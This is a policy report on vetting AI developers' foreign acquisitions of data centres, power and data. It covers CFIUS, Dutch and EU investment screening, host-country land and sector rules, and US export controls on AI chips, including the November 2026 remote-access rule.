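# Vetting AI developers' large acquisitions of compute, data and energy in weakly regulated jurisdictions

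## What AI developers acquire abroad, and who can check the deals

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, need tens of thousands of specialised chips, buildings to hold them, electricity to run and cool them, and large bodies of data to train the models. These companies, and the cloud providers and investment funds that supply them, now acquire these resources in many countries, some of which have weak land law, no authority that reviews foreign investors, or regulators with very few staff. Vetting is a check on such an acquisition, before or after signature, by people who can refuse the deal, change its terms or make them public.

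A data centre is a building or campus full of computers, with the power lines and cooling they need. Engineers measure its size by the electric power it can draw, and a one-gigawatt (GW) campus draws about as much as a large nuclear reactor generates. AI data centres are used for training, in which thousands of chips run together for weeks or months to produce a model, and for inference, in which the finished model answers users' requests. "Compute" usually means the processing capacity that both use. The host state is the country where the site, the power or the data is located. The supplier state is the country whose export law governs the chips, in practice mainly the United States.

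### Compute, power and data

A developer can obtain compute abroad by building its own data centre, renting capacity from a cloud company, or installing its own machines in a colocation site, where an operator provides the building, power and cooling. Google has announced that it will spend $15 billion between 2025 and 2030 to build a data centre site of about 1 GW in the Indian city of Visakhapatnam, according to *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, July 2026), a note from the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's arm for private investment. Google is both an AI developer and a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that run very large cloud data centres worldwide. OpenAI and Anthropic are not hyperscalers, and they rent much of the compute they use.

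Whether a developer builds or rents affects how easily others can check the deal. A developer that builds has to buy or lease land, apply for permits and register a company, so local officials know it is there. A developer that rents does none of this and may have no legal presence in the country.

Electricity is harder to move than chips, so developers secure it locally, commonly through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular producer on set terms. Aykut and colleagues see a benefit in this, because a data centre that commits to buying for many years can make a new solar or wind farm worth financing. The Tony Blair Institute is more sceptical. Its *Powering AI in the Global South* (2024) says that investment in power for AI often meets only the data centres' own demand and generally makes no provision for other local buyers.

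A developer can also reserve a grid connection years before it needs the power. *Data centre dash*, a guide for investors by the law firm Ashurst, describes British "zombie" projects that hold places in the connection queue without land or planning consent, lengthening the wait for others. Other developers plan to generate their own power or tie a site to one source, as Microsoft and the Emirati technology group G42 proposed to do with geothermal energy in Kenya. OpenAI and a local company, Sur Energy, have signed a letter of intent for a complex in Argentina of up to 500 megawatts that would run on small nuclear reactors. They put its cost at up to $25 billion, but a letter of intent does not normally oblige anyone to build.

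The simplest way to acquire data is to buy it outright. A developer can also license a dataset, paying to use it for a set purpose and time while the owner keeps it. Some developers may get access in return for services, for instance when a ministry or hospital that cannot afford modern software opens its records to a company that supplies the software cheaply. A developer can also collect data itself by copying websites, recording the users of an app, or paying local workers to speak, photograph or label things. Copying data takes nothing away from the original holder and needs no building, so a developer can finish acquiring it before any official hears of it. The law also links data to compute, because foreign firms have to build or lease storage in countries that require companies to keep certain data inside their borders.

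### Whose name is on the contract

The documents a host government receives often don't name the AI developer. Aykut and colleagues describe how colocation companies such as Equinix and Digital Realty usually acquire the land, secure the power permits and put up the building, and hyperscalers then lease the space or develop the site jointly with them. Infrastructure funds and private lenders provide a growing share of the money.

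In a typical chain, an AI developer in California might want more capacity for its users in South-East Asia and sign a contract with an American cloud company to use a fixed number of chips for several years. The cloud company has no free space in the region, so its Malaysian subsidiary leases halls from a colocation operator. The operator has set up a separate company for this one campus, because lenders like a borrower with a single asset and no other debts. This project company buys the land from a plantation owner, applies for building permission and signs the supply contract with the electricity utility. The landowner and the utility have dealt with a company they had never heard of, and the developer is named only in a confidential contract between two American firms. Malaysia is a realistic setting. GZERO Media (2026) reported in August that data centres there are going up on former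 palm-oil land and that some can serve demand across the border in Singapore.

Actual projects can involve even more parties. Stargate UAE, a planned 1 GW cluster in the United Arab Emirates, involves seven companies: G42, the data-centre company Khazna, OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank.

Each official along such a chain deals with only one link. The land registrar knows the project company, and the utility knows how much power that company has requested. The American export licensing officer knows who will receive the chips, but perhaps not whose models will run on them. Unless the law requires the companies to name both the final customer and the beneficial owner (the person who ultimately owns or controls a company), nobody in government may be able to combine this information.

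Investors can also choose the links with legal advantages in mind. Ashurst's partners advise clients to consider investment treaties at the outset, for example by routing the investment through a company in a country that has such a treaty with the host state. This is lawful, and it can give the investor the right to bring a claim against the host before an international tribunal. But it means that the nationality an investor states on its application may result from legal planning.

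### How much money, and why it goes abroad

Aykut and colleagues count almost 3,000 data centres built in emerging and developing economies since 2000, more than half of them in the past few years. Annual investment there rose from about $6 billion in 2015 to a peak of about $31 billion in 2024. For the latest annual investment, they report more than $25 billion in the text but $23.2 billion in the chart. The totals combine reported and estimated costs, and the recent years include projects that are still only planned.

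Announced cross-border data-centre investment worldwide is far larger. Aykut and colleagues' chart shows $322 billion for 2025, more than double the $146 billion for 2024, although their text gives the rise as 74 per cent. Emerging economies drew roughly 40 per cent of the projects, but rich countries received most of the money. In January 2026 UNCTAD, the United Nations body for trade and development, put the 2025 total at more than $270 billion. The figure in its *World Investment Report 2026* is almost $350 billion, for a wider category that includes AI software and cybersecurity. The IFC note and the UNCTAD report rely on the same commercial database of announced projects, fDi Markets, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation. UNCTAD's economists also say that companies delay, shrink or cancel some of what they announce.

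Most of this money does not go to weakly regulated places. Real Asset Insight's *Land markets split as data centres hit $270bn and industrial investment weakens* (2026) lists France, the United States and South Korea as the largest recipients in 2025, with Brazil, Thailand, India and Malaysia also in the top ten. UNCTAD's October 2026 release, published in French as allAfrica's *L'investissement mondial augmente alors que le nombre de nouveaux projets diminue* (2026), reports a $32 billion fall in the announced value of new data centres in developing economies, which suggests a further shift towards rich countries. Sums that are small globally can still be very large for the countries that receive them. Nigeria and South Africa, for example, have each attracted more than $5 billion since 2020.

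Investors go to emerging markets largely because they cannot get power quickly enough at home. Ashurst's partners cite waits of one to three years for a grid connection in the United States, and up to seven in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. Land and labour are often cheaper abroad. There is also demand in these markets, since emerging countries other than China have half of the world's internet users but less than a tenth of its data-centre capacity.

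Forecasts differ on which kind of AI work will move abroad. Heather West, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that training can happen almost anywhere, whereas inference has to be close to users because small delays matter. By that reasoning, training should follow cheap electricity, which would make Trinidad and Tobago, with its natural gas and several undersea cables, a good candidate. Aykut and colleagues instead expect training to stay concentrated in places with very strong grids and see little opportunity in it for most developing countries. They expect inference to drive demand in Asia and Latin America.

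It is less clear whether lax rules themselves attract investors. Aykut and colleagues list a predictable regulatory environment among the things investors look for, and cite power shortages in South Africa and Viet Nam as deterrents. The Tony Blair Institute's researchers, however, found countries offering lower taxes, government guarantees and looser environmental requirements to win projects. Both findings can be true, since an investor may want firm contracts and a reliable grid and still accept a weak environmental regulator. A government that cannot offer a reliable grid also has more reason to make concessions on other terms.

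### What "weakly regulated" means

The label "weakly regulated" is too vague to check when applied to a whole country. One can test it by dividing it into separate gaps and asking, for each, whether a law exists and whether anybody enforces it.

Few developing countries screen foreign investment, which means reviewing a foreign investor's deal, usually on grounds of national security or public order. UNCTAD counts 52 economies that screen on national security grounds, and only 10 of them are developing economies. Most developing countries rely instead on fixed rules, such as a ban on foreigners in a given sector or a cap on their shareholding. UNCTAD's economists point out that these rules can fail to cover control that an investor gains through a contract, a minority stake or access to sensitive data. AI developers use such contracts when they rent compute or license data.

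Insecure land rights call for a separate check of whether the land register covers the land that people actually use, including land that families or communities hold by custom without a title deed. If it does not, a project company can buy the land from whoever holds a title deed, or from the state, and the people on the land have no document to support an objection.

Contracts stay secret where no law requires the government to publish them, or where the parties have agreed to keep them confidential. A member of parliament or a journalist can check whether a power contract is secret by asking for it and any guarantee behind it. Even with a privacy law, a country has an effective data regulator only if some office has the staff and legal power to demand a contract, inspect how a company handles records and order a transfer to stop.

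Investors can often avoid weak local courts, but a farmer who disputes a land sale usually cannot. Ashurst's partners recommend that investors choose a foreign governing law, often English, and international arbitration, which they describe as private and "apart from local court systems". Treaties can also let investors take states to arbitration. UNCTAD counts 1,463 such cases, and almost 80 per cent of the new ones in 2025 were against developing countries. Ashurst's partners also advise investors who sign with a state to ask for stabilisation clauses, which protect them against later changes in the rules unless the state pays compensation. A state that closes a regulatory gap after signing may therefore have to compensate the investor.

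A country's wealth does not determine which gaps it has. Dublin is one of Europe's five dominant data-centre markets, yet Ireland's screening regime took effect only recently, in the same twelve months as those of Greece, Bulgaria and Croatia, according to Mondaq's *Navigating in the dark foreign direct investment landscape remains unpredictable*. The Lao People's Democratic Republic, a much poorer country, has prior approval requirements for foreign investment that expressly mention national security. It may still have other gaps, which is the reason to check for each one separately.

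### Who can vet a deal, and for whom

People who check these deals protect different things, and a deal that is harmless in one respect can do damage in another.

| Interest | What can go wrong | Who usually checks |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A hostile state gains control of infrastructure, chips or data | Host state's screening office; supplier state's export licensing office |
| Landholders | Families lose land without consent or fair payment | Land authorities, courts, development lenders |
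| Public money | Tax breaks or guarantees cost more than the project returns | Finance ministry, auditors, legislature |
| Personal data | A company uses records in ways their subjects never agreed to | Data regulator, courts |
| Competition | A few firms tie up capacity, power or data that rivals need | Competition authority |

The host state has the widest powers to check a deal, since the project needs its land, grid and permits, but it is often also the deal's main promoter. When Trinidad and Tobago signed data-centre agreements with American companies in July 2026, officials spoke of more than 5,000 jobs, while critics asked what the country was getting in return for its electricity and water. It helps to know how many of the jobs will outlast construction. CloudHQ, for example, expects a $4.8 billion campus in Mexico to create 7,200 construction jobs and 900 permanent ones.

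The supplier state can influence projects far outside its territory by refusing to license the chips. It is concerned mainly with its own security but also has commercial aims. Through the American AI Exports Program, the US government encourages sales of American AI hardware and software abroad, partly to keep other countries from depending on Chinese systems. Villagers' land claims are unlikely to weigh much in a licensing decision.

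Lenders can make a loan conditional on proper land purchase, environmental studies or anti-bribery controls, and can stop lending if the borrower breaks the terms. Their influence depends on whether the project needs their money, and a hyperscaler can fund a great deal from its own cash. Courts and legislatures tend to get involved late, often after the agreement is signed. A court can suspend or annul the agreement, and a legislature may be able to withhold the guarantee or tax exemption that the deal depends on.

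Outside monitors, such as journalists, researchers and campaign groups, cannot stop a deal, but they can publish what the parties have kept to themselves. The Tony Blair Institute notes that companies often do not disclose how much energy and water their data centres use, and that disclosure can provoke a backlash. It cites Uruguay and the Mexican state of Querétaro, where residents protested against the strain that data centres put on local water and power.

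## How host governments screen foreign investors

A screening law lets a host government make foreign investors get permission before completing a deal, so screening is one of the earliest chances to refuse an unsuitable buyer. But lawmakers designed most of these laws for takeovers. The American committee that reviews foreign investment began in 1975 as an observer, and the government gained the power to prohibit acquisitions in 1988, according to the law firm Kirkland's *CFIUS at 50* (2026). AI developers often obtain compute without a takeover, by building a new data center campus or renting space in someone else's. Whether anyone reviews such a deal depends on how the law defines an investment.

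### From filing to decision

A case normally begins when the investor files a description of the deal with the authority. Whether the investor has to file usually depends on the local company's sector, the share of votes the investor will hold, the size of the facility and the investor's nationality. Countries combine these criteria differently. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) relies mainly on a list of sensitive sectors, while the Dutch rules for data centres set a minimum number of megawatts and apply regardless of nationality.

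In the United States, foreign investment is screened by the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal departments chaired by the Treasury. Most filings are voluntary. According to Proskauer's *Treasury Issues Final CFIUS Rules Implementing FIRRMA*, filing is compulsory in two situations, both involving American companies that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data (known as TID businesses). An investor must file if the company's work involves critical technologies, or if a foreign government would gain a substantial interest in the company. Investors can choose between a short declaration and a full notice. The law firm Wiley's alert on the *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* says that 51 of the 140 declarations made in 2025 were compulsory.

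Investors file voluntarily because clearance protects them. Once CFIUS has cleared a deal, it can reopen it only in special circumstances, such as a material misstatement or a serious breach of the conditions. An investor that does not file risks the committee finding the deal anyway. In 2025 CFIUS staff identified thousands of unfiled transactions through intelligence, press reports, tips and other agencies. Kirkland's lawyers report that the staff looked closely at 90 of these, opened official inquiries into 62 and asked for a filing in nine.

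The investor then has to disclose who it is. Under the EU regulation, the information that a national authority shares with other member states includes the investor's name and activities, its beneficial owner, the ownership of its whole corporate group, the value of the deal, the source of the money, and who owns the target company before and after the deal. Beneficial owners include anyone who ultimately profits from the investment, or on whose behalf another person makes it, so naming a front man or a trust is not enough. If nobody can identify such a person, as with many listed companies, the authority records the highest identifiable entity in the ownership chain. Investors have 15 days to answer a request for information, though the authority can extend this.

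This list does not include the target's customers. If a foreign fund buys a colocation operator, the file may therefore name every shareholder in the ownership chain but not the AI developer that will occupy the data halls, unless an official asks.

CFIUS's annual report for 2025 describes the American process. The committee answers a declaration within 30 days. It reviews a full notice for up to 45 days and, if it needs more time, investigates for up to 45 more. Deals that involve critical infrastructure or a foreign government go to investigation unless the committee finds that they will not impair national security. In exceptional cases it can extend an investigation by 15 days. In the EU, the member state's authority decides after a first review of at most 45 days and, if necessary, an in-depth investigation, for which the regulation sets no common time limit.

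The legal test is narrow in both systems. CFIUS may consider only national security. EU authorities consider "security or public order", and the regulation requires them to examine effects on, among other things, critical infrastructure and the land it needs, the supply of essential inputs, sensitive information (including personal data) and nearby military sites. They also look at whether the investor is likely to pursue a foreign government's aims, whether its home law obliges it to share information with intelligence services without due process, and whether its ownership is opaque, any of which counts against it. Neither test covers whether the state is granting excessive tax breaks or whether the project will raise the neighbours' electricity bills.

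If officials find a risk, they look first for conditions that would remove it. The EU regulation allows a prohibition only where nothing else is adequate. Conditions may change the investor's voting rights, limit its access to sensitive technology, require the company to buy critical parts from approved suppliers, or keep certain data inside the Union. CFIUS can go further with a proxy agreement, which lets the investor keep the economic benefit of its shares while people acceptable to the committee vote them. CFIUS cannot prohibit a deal, so it refers the case to the President, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision. Many investors withdraw before the President decides.

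After approving an investment with conditions, governments need to check for years that the investor is meeting them. In 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements that set such conditions, but its staff made only 40 site visits, down from 79 in 2024. Kirkland's lawyers attribute the drop to lapses in the federal budget. The committee reported no fines for 2025, whereas in 2024 it described four for broken agreements and one for a misleading notice.

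Enforcement can take years. Suirui, a Chinese group, bought the American technology company Jupiter Systems in 2020, but President Trump did not order it to sell until 2025. The Justice Department has since sued Suirui for allegedly missing the deadline, and a federal court has granted a preliminary injunction. A&O Shearman's *Navigating in the dark* describes the suit as the first of its kind. In the five years between the purchase and the order, Suirui had access to whatever the committee was worried about. EU lawmakers cited the same problem when they made investors in sensitive sectors wait for approval, because nobody can take back information that a buyer has already seen.

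### When a data centre falls under the US committee

CFIUS can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of a business in the United States, in any sector. The Code of Federal Regulations, under *Control*, defines control as a power that exists "whether or not exercised", and a dominant minority of the votes can be enough. A foreign investor that buys half of a company can still be reviewed even if it promises not to use its votes for ten years.

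Whether the rule on control applies to a data centre purchase often depends on whether the investor is buying a business or only a building. *Transactions that are covered control transactions*, a list of worked examples in the same code, describes a foreign company that buys an empty warehouse. The warehouse is not a business, so the rule does not apply. If the company also takes over the staff, the customer list, the equipment and the software that runs the warehouse, it is buying a business and the rule applies. By the same reasoning, the rule would cover the purchase of a data hall with technicians and paying tenants, but not an empty one.

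A similar test applies to joint ventures, which are common in this industry. If a foreign developer contributes money and managers and an American partner contributes only land and equipment, the venture usually falls outside the rule. If the partner also contributes intellectual property and other assets that together make up a working business, CFIUS can review the venture.

Smaller stakes matter only if the target is a TID business and the investor gains certain rights. The law firm Carter Ledyard lists these as access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer's place on the board, or a say in important decisions about the sensitive part of the business. According to ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*, a data centre can qualify as a TID business if it shares a site with a submarine cable landing station, develops or produces critical technology such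 as export-controlled computing hardware or AI systems, or holds sensitive personal data of Americans. Even a very large inland campus doesn't qualify on those grounds if it does none of these things.

A separate Treasury Department regulation on real estate lets CFIUS review certain purchases, leases and concessions even when no business changes hands. Coverage depends on location, especially closeness to listed military installations. Cozen O'Connor's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) counts only 14 such cases in 2025, seven declarations and seven notices.

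Lawyers disagree somewhat about how strict CFIUS is with data centres. Freshfields' *Digital infrastructure* (2026) describes the United States as comparatively open, especially to passive investors, and cites announcements of $20 billion each from Saudi and Emirati sources. Kirkland's lawyers expect CFIUS to treat foreign money in data-centre capacity, and in the power plants and grid equipment that serve it, as "presumptively sensitive". Both firms earn fees from advising investors on CFIUS filings. They give much the same practical advice, which is that a fund that wants only a financial return should not ask for board seats or a look at the system architecture.

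### The Dutch threshold and the EU regulation

The Netherlands chose a rule that is much easier to apply. Since October 2020, anyone who acquires 30 per cent or more of the votes in a data centre with an installed capacity of at least 50 megawatts (MW) has had to notify the authorities. The rule also covers providers of data-centre services to critical government bodies. According to Freshfields, Dutch and other European buyers are not exempt. The Dutch authority can therefore investigate who really owns a buyer after the filing arrives, whereas a state that exempts its own nationals has to find this out before it knows whether its rule applies.

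The threshold does not seem to have led to many interventions. Freshfields' lawyers know of no published decision that prohibits a data-centre acquisition or attaches conditions to one. The deals may have been harmless, or officials may have settled their concerns informally, but outsiders cannot tell which without published decisions.

Other European countries use different criteria. Germany screens investments in data centres as small as 3.5 MW. The United Kingdom currently screens only investments in data centres that serve certain public authorities, directly or indirectly, but ministers plan to extend screening to all third-party-operated data centres in late 2026 or early 2027.

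EU law used to let member states decide whether to screen foreign investors at all. Fourteen of them had no screening mechanism when the first EU regulation entered into force in April 2019, according to JD Supra's *Update to the EU FDI Screening Regulation*, so an investor could enter the single market through one of those states. All members have since passed screening laws, with Cyprus the last to do so in October 2025. The new regulation, which the Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2026, makes screening compulsory and will apply from 17 January 2028. It also covers purchases that a foreign investor makes through a subsidiary inside the EU, which the old rules did not cover.

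Every member state will have to require prior authorisation for foreign investment in a common list of sectors. The list includes companies that research certain AI technologies or make semiconductors. It includes data centre companies, like others in digital infrastructure, only if the state where they are established has classed them as critical after assessing their importance for national security and vital services. Two neighbouring countries could therefore treat identical data centres differently.

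Other EU member states and the European Commission can comment on a case but cannot decide it. If a foreign state controls the investor, the host must notify them within 15 days of the filing. Member states then normally have 20 days to send comments, and the Commission has 30 to give an opinion. The host must give these "due consideration" and explain its decision afterwards.

The regulation does not require prior authorisation for greenfield investment, in which a foreign company builds something new instead of buying an existing business, but member states may cover such projects in their national laws. Other members can raise concerns about an unreviewed project up to 15 months after completion, and if the host still decides not to screen it, it must explain why in writing. For a large AI campus on a greenfield site, this procedure may be the only European check on the investor.

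### What the main host countries outside Europe have

Few developing countries have rules of this kind, according to UNCTAD's count, and governments competing for data centres have little reason to add a review.

India is the largest of these hosts and has among the most open rules for data centres. Foreigners may own 100 per cent of a data centre under the "automatic route", which requires no prior government approval (Morgan Lewis, *Legal and National Security Hurdles Facing Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments*, 2026). In February 2026 the government added a 20-year tax break for companies that use data centres built in the country. An important exception is Press Note 3 of April 2020, which required investors from countries that share a land border with India, in practice mainly China, to obtain approval. It does not cover American or Emirati developers.

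South Africa's Competition Amendment Act of 2018 provides for a committee to review mergers on security grounds when the buyer is foreign. The government had not brought that part of the act into force by the start of 2025, and the provision would not cover a data center campus that a foreign company builds for itself.

In Kenya, Malaysia, Brazil and Indonesia, the long-standing rules concern land or sectors. Kenya's 2010 constitution allows non-citizens to hold land only on leases of up to 99 years. Malaysia's National Land Code requires foreign companies to get the state government's consent before acquiring land. Brazil's Law 5,709 of 1971 restricts foreigners' purchases of rural land. Indonesia's Presidential Regulation 10 of 2021 opens all sectors to private investors except those it closes or reserves.

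None of these four is a general security review. Officials applying them check whether the sector is open to foreigners or how the investor will hold the land, but have no duty to find out who will control the machines or whose data they will process. All four are several years old, so anyone relying on them should check for amendments.

### One campus, three routes

In this hypothetical case, Kita Models, a privately owned Japanese AI developer, wants 200 MW of computing capacity abroad. It can buy Brook Data, a local company that already runs a campus of that size for banks and websites. It can set up a local subsidiary and build a new campus on farmland away from any military site. Or it can sign a ten-year contract with Brook Data for 200 MW of space and power, with Brook still running the site. All three routes give Kita the same capacity. The table applies four sets of rules to each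 route, assuming in each case that the campus is in the country where those rules apply.

| Rules | Buying Brook Data | Building through a new subsidiary | Leasing for ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Covered; filing usually voluntary | Not covered | Usually not covered |
| Netherlands | Compulsory notification | No acquisition of votes, so no notification | No acquisition of votes, so no notification |
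| EU minimum from January 2028 | Prior authorisation if the state has classed Brook as critical | No prior authorisation, unless national law requires it | Not covered unless the contract gives Kita influence over Brook |
| India | Automatic route | Automatic route | No investment in a company |

Buying all of Brook would put Kita under both American and Dutch review, because Kita would hold all the votes and Brook's 200 MW is four times the Dutch minimum. If Kita bought only 25 per cent, it would stay under the Dutch threshold on votes. The American rules set no fixed percentage, so CFIUS could still ask whether 25 per cent makes Kita the dominant shareholder, or whether a board seat makes the deal reviewable because Brook holds sensitive data about its customers' clients.

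If Kita builds its own data centre, it acquires no existing business. In a nearly identical example in the American code, a foreign company forms a new subsidiary, finances and constructs a plant, hires people and buys technology, and this does not count as acquiring an American business. CFIUS could examine the purchase of the farmland only if the site were in a sensitive location. The Dutch duty to notify applies when an investor acquires votes in a data centre, so it would not cover Kita, which has always held all the votes in its own subsidiary. In the Netherlands planning law would be the more likely obstacle, because the government introduced a moratorium in 2022 on new hyperscale data centres of 70 MW or more.

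A lease is even further from what these laws regulate. According to FindLaw's text of the American definition, CFIUS can treat a long lease as a takeover only if the tenant makes substantially all the business decisions about the leased operation as though it owned it. Brook keeps its staff, other contracts and management, so Kita does not meet that test. The real estate rule is wider. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), an exclusive right to occupy part of a site and fix equipment to it for a set period can count as a lease, so CFIUS might be able to review the contract if Brook's campus stood beside a listed air base. That argument would be hard to make if Kita rented computing time from a cloud company and occupied no space on the site.

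The EU regulation is more open to interpretation. Under its preamble, an investor may gain real influence over a company through contracts, including through leverage from a supplier relationship. A customer that takes all 200 MW, pays for the next building in advance and can veto Brook's budget might come close to having such influence, but an ordinary tenant would not.

Kita could also accept warrants, which are rights to buy Brook's shares later at a set price. The American definition of a transaction includes converting such rights into shares, so a lease that began outside the rules could lead to a review years later.

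The laws leave out new construction because they locate the danger in the transfer of an existing company, with its secrets and customers, to a foreign owner. A new building has neither when it opens. That reasoning works reasonably well for a car factory, but a data centre may soon become important to the local grid and may serve hospitals and ministries within a few years. By then there is no transaction to review, because the builder has owned it from the start. For data centres outside the United States, *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) points out that American export controls can still apply to the chips inside.

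Some governments want to close the gap. The America First Investment Policy, which the Trump administration issued in February 2025, signals an intention to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield projects. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) describes this as a direction to consider new powers, which does not itself change the law. Host states with no screening law could write a simpler rule than any in the table, requiring notification of every data centre above a certain number of megawatts, whoever owns it and however the user obtains it.

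### How often governments intervene

CFIUS reviewed 347 filings in 2025. The table gives the outcomes as Kirkland's lawyers report them from the committee's annual report.

| Filing and outcome, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Declarations | 140 |
| Cleared | 92 |
| Committee asked for a full notice | 36 |
| Committee could not reach a conclusion | 11 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |
| Notices | 207 |
| Went to investigation | 114 |
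| Withdrawn and filed again | 51 |
| Withdrawn, deal abandoned | 10 |
| Cleared with conditions | 15 |
| Prohibited by the President | 2 |

The categories for notices overlap because a notice can go to investigation and later be withdrawn. Investors often withdraw and refile to gain time to negotiate conditions, so the 207 notices represent fewer deals, about 170 by Kirkland's estimate. Seven of the ten abandoned deals failed for security reasons, because either the committee found no conditions that would work or the parties refused the ones it proposed. Risky deals therefore end in abandonment more often than in formal prohibition.

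Even the two prohibitions, the Jupiter Systems order and President Biden's block on Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, differ a good deal. CFIUS reviewed the Nippon Steel purchase again under President Trump, and the government allowed it under a security agreement. As part of that approval, the government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures.

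European figures are similar. EU member states unconditionally cleared 86 per cent of the cases they decided in 2024, according to the European Commission's latest screening report. The British government attached conditions to 11 deals in 2025 and blocked a graphene joint venture between a British firm and a Chinese investor. A&O Shearman compared a larger set of countries and found that half of them cleared more than 98 per cent of notified deals without conditions.

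These figures count only filed deals. They leave out investors who built or leased to avoid a review, and those who decided not to bid. A low refusal rate may mean that investors prepare carefully or that the process rarely examines the deals that matter, and the published totals don't show which.

### Opacity, deterrence and whose security

Critics call the process opaque, and the evidence supports them. With few exceptions, American law forbids CFIUS to reveal what the parties tell it, or even that they have filed. Its annual report does not give the content of individual agreements. EU states will have to publish yearly reports, but with anonymised totals. Courts offer limited help. In a British case about a semiconductor deal that the government prohibited in 2024, judges found that the final order gave insufficient reasons but refused to overturn it.

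Defenders reply that a public file would give rivals and foreign intelligence services the information the review is meant to protect. They can also point to safeguards. The EU regulation guarantees the parties a hearing before an adverse decision and a right to go to court, and in July 2026 CFIUS published a list of eight kinds of risk with sample conditions for each. These safeguards help the investor, who knows that a case exists, but a resident, a local councillor or a competing company may never find out about it.

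Whether screening deters investment is less clear. A&O Shearman reports that investors abandoned several energy deals in 2025 because reviews took too long or made completion too uncertain. Dechert's lawyers also think outcomes are becoming less predictable as governments widen their rules. In the United States, funding lapses paused the deadlines for active cases for more than 120 days in total. However, CFIUS says it cleared 67 per cent of transactions in the first stage, excluding days when it had no funds, and A&O Shearman found that most reviews in the countries it compared end within three months.

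Investment patterns also give some support to defenders of screening. France and the United States both screen foreign investors, and both were among the three largest recipients of cross-border data-centre investment in 2025. But they have large markets and many customers. A small country with neither might lose more from a three-month delay, particularly if a neighbour offers a site without the wait.

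Screening laws are meant to protect the state, so the objection that they don't protect the people on the land is largely correct. In the European Commission's *EU strengthens its foreign investment screening framework* (2026), Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, described the new regulation as a step in reinforcing "economic security". That test does not cover a family's unregistered claim to a field. Under the regulation, farming counts towards food security, in particular where the target holds more than 10,000 hectares of farmland, and human rights count where an investor is likely to use the investment to support serious abuses.

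Defenders of screening only for security say that land, labour and environmental laws deal with other harms, and that a security office would handle them badly. This argument is good where those laws work, but much weaker in a country that sets up a screening office while its land register is incomplete, because officials may present the office's clearance of a project as general approval.

The EU regulation does give outsiders one way to contribute to screening. Screening authorities must publish contact details so that others, including the civil society groups and trade unions named in the preamble, can send them information about an investment in confidence. Such a tip can start a case. But an authority that learns through the EU's exchange system who ultimately owns a project company may use that information only for the purpose for which it received it, unless whoever supplied it agrees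 to another use. A land office or tax inspector who needed to know the owner would normally have to trace them again from scratch.

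## How chip-supplying countries vet data centres abroad

A developer that builds its own data centre or rents space in another can often stay outside investment screening, but it still needs chips, and American export law governs the most powerful AI chips wherever they are. When a foreign data centre needs an American licence to receive them, US officials can ask who owns the site, who will use it and how the operator protects the hardware, and they can refuse the licence. Export licensing can therefore provide a review of projects in countries that don't conduct their own.

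The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences. Its rules cover exports of controlled items from the United States, shipments of those items between foreign countries, and transfers within a foreign country. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology. According to the National Law Review (2026), these chips remain subject to the rules after they are built into foreign-made servers.

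BIS came closest to vetting foreign data centres themselves in 2024, when it offered operators advance approval. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) describes a review in which BIS could ask an operator for detailed information about its customers, security measures and compliance procedures. The host government also had to give the United States assurances about the technology. BIS abolished this scheme in November 2026 with a rule that focuses on who uses the computing power.

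### From the AI Diffusion Rule to the rule of November 2026

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, days before it left office. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, but relaxed this requirement for some destinations. Eighteen allies and partners could receive chips without a licence. For many other countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally approve applications up to a cap for each country, and for the most sensitive countries it would normally refuse them. Small orders needed no licence.

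The rule also offered approvals for trusted operators. A company with the broadest approval could build data centres almost anywhere without further permission, as long as it kept at least 75 per cent of its controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. BIS designed these approvals recognising that different companies may own a building, guard it, own the machines inside and use the computing power.

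Most of the duties would have started on 15 May 2025, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month the Trump administration, facing protests from industry and partner governments, said it would not enforce the rule. Even with enforcement, Chinese companies could still have used chips in other countries, such as Malaysia, over the internet. Lennart Heim, a researcher on computing power, made this point in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion recorded when the rule came out.

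The Commerce Department drafted a replacement in early 2026, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 chips, but later withdrew it. The withdrawal left exporters unsure which older rules still applied. According to Wise (2026), a lawyer at Crowell & Moring, BIS confirmed on 31 May that exporters still needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, even if the company took delivery elsewhere. The guidance did not settle what happens when such a company only rents access to chips that somebody else owns.

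The rule on renting has been in force since 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public could comment, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

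### The test of who uses the computing power

Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to a data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to restricted companies. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of a chip's computing power in US export law. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The requirement covers data centres anywhere outside the United States, including those of American companies.

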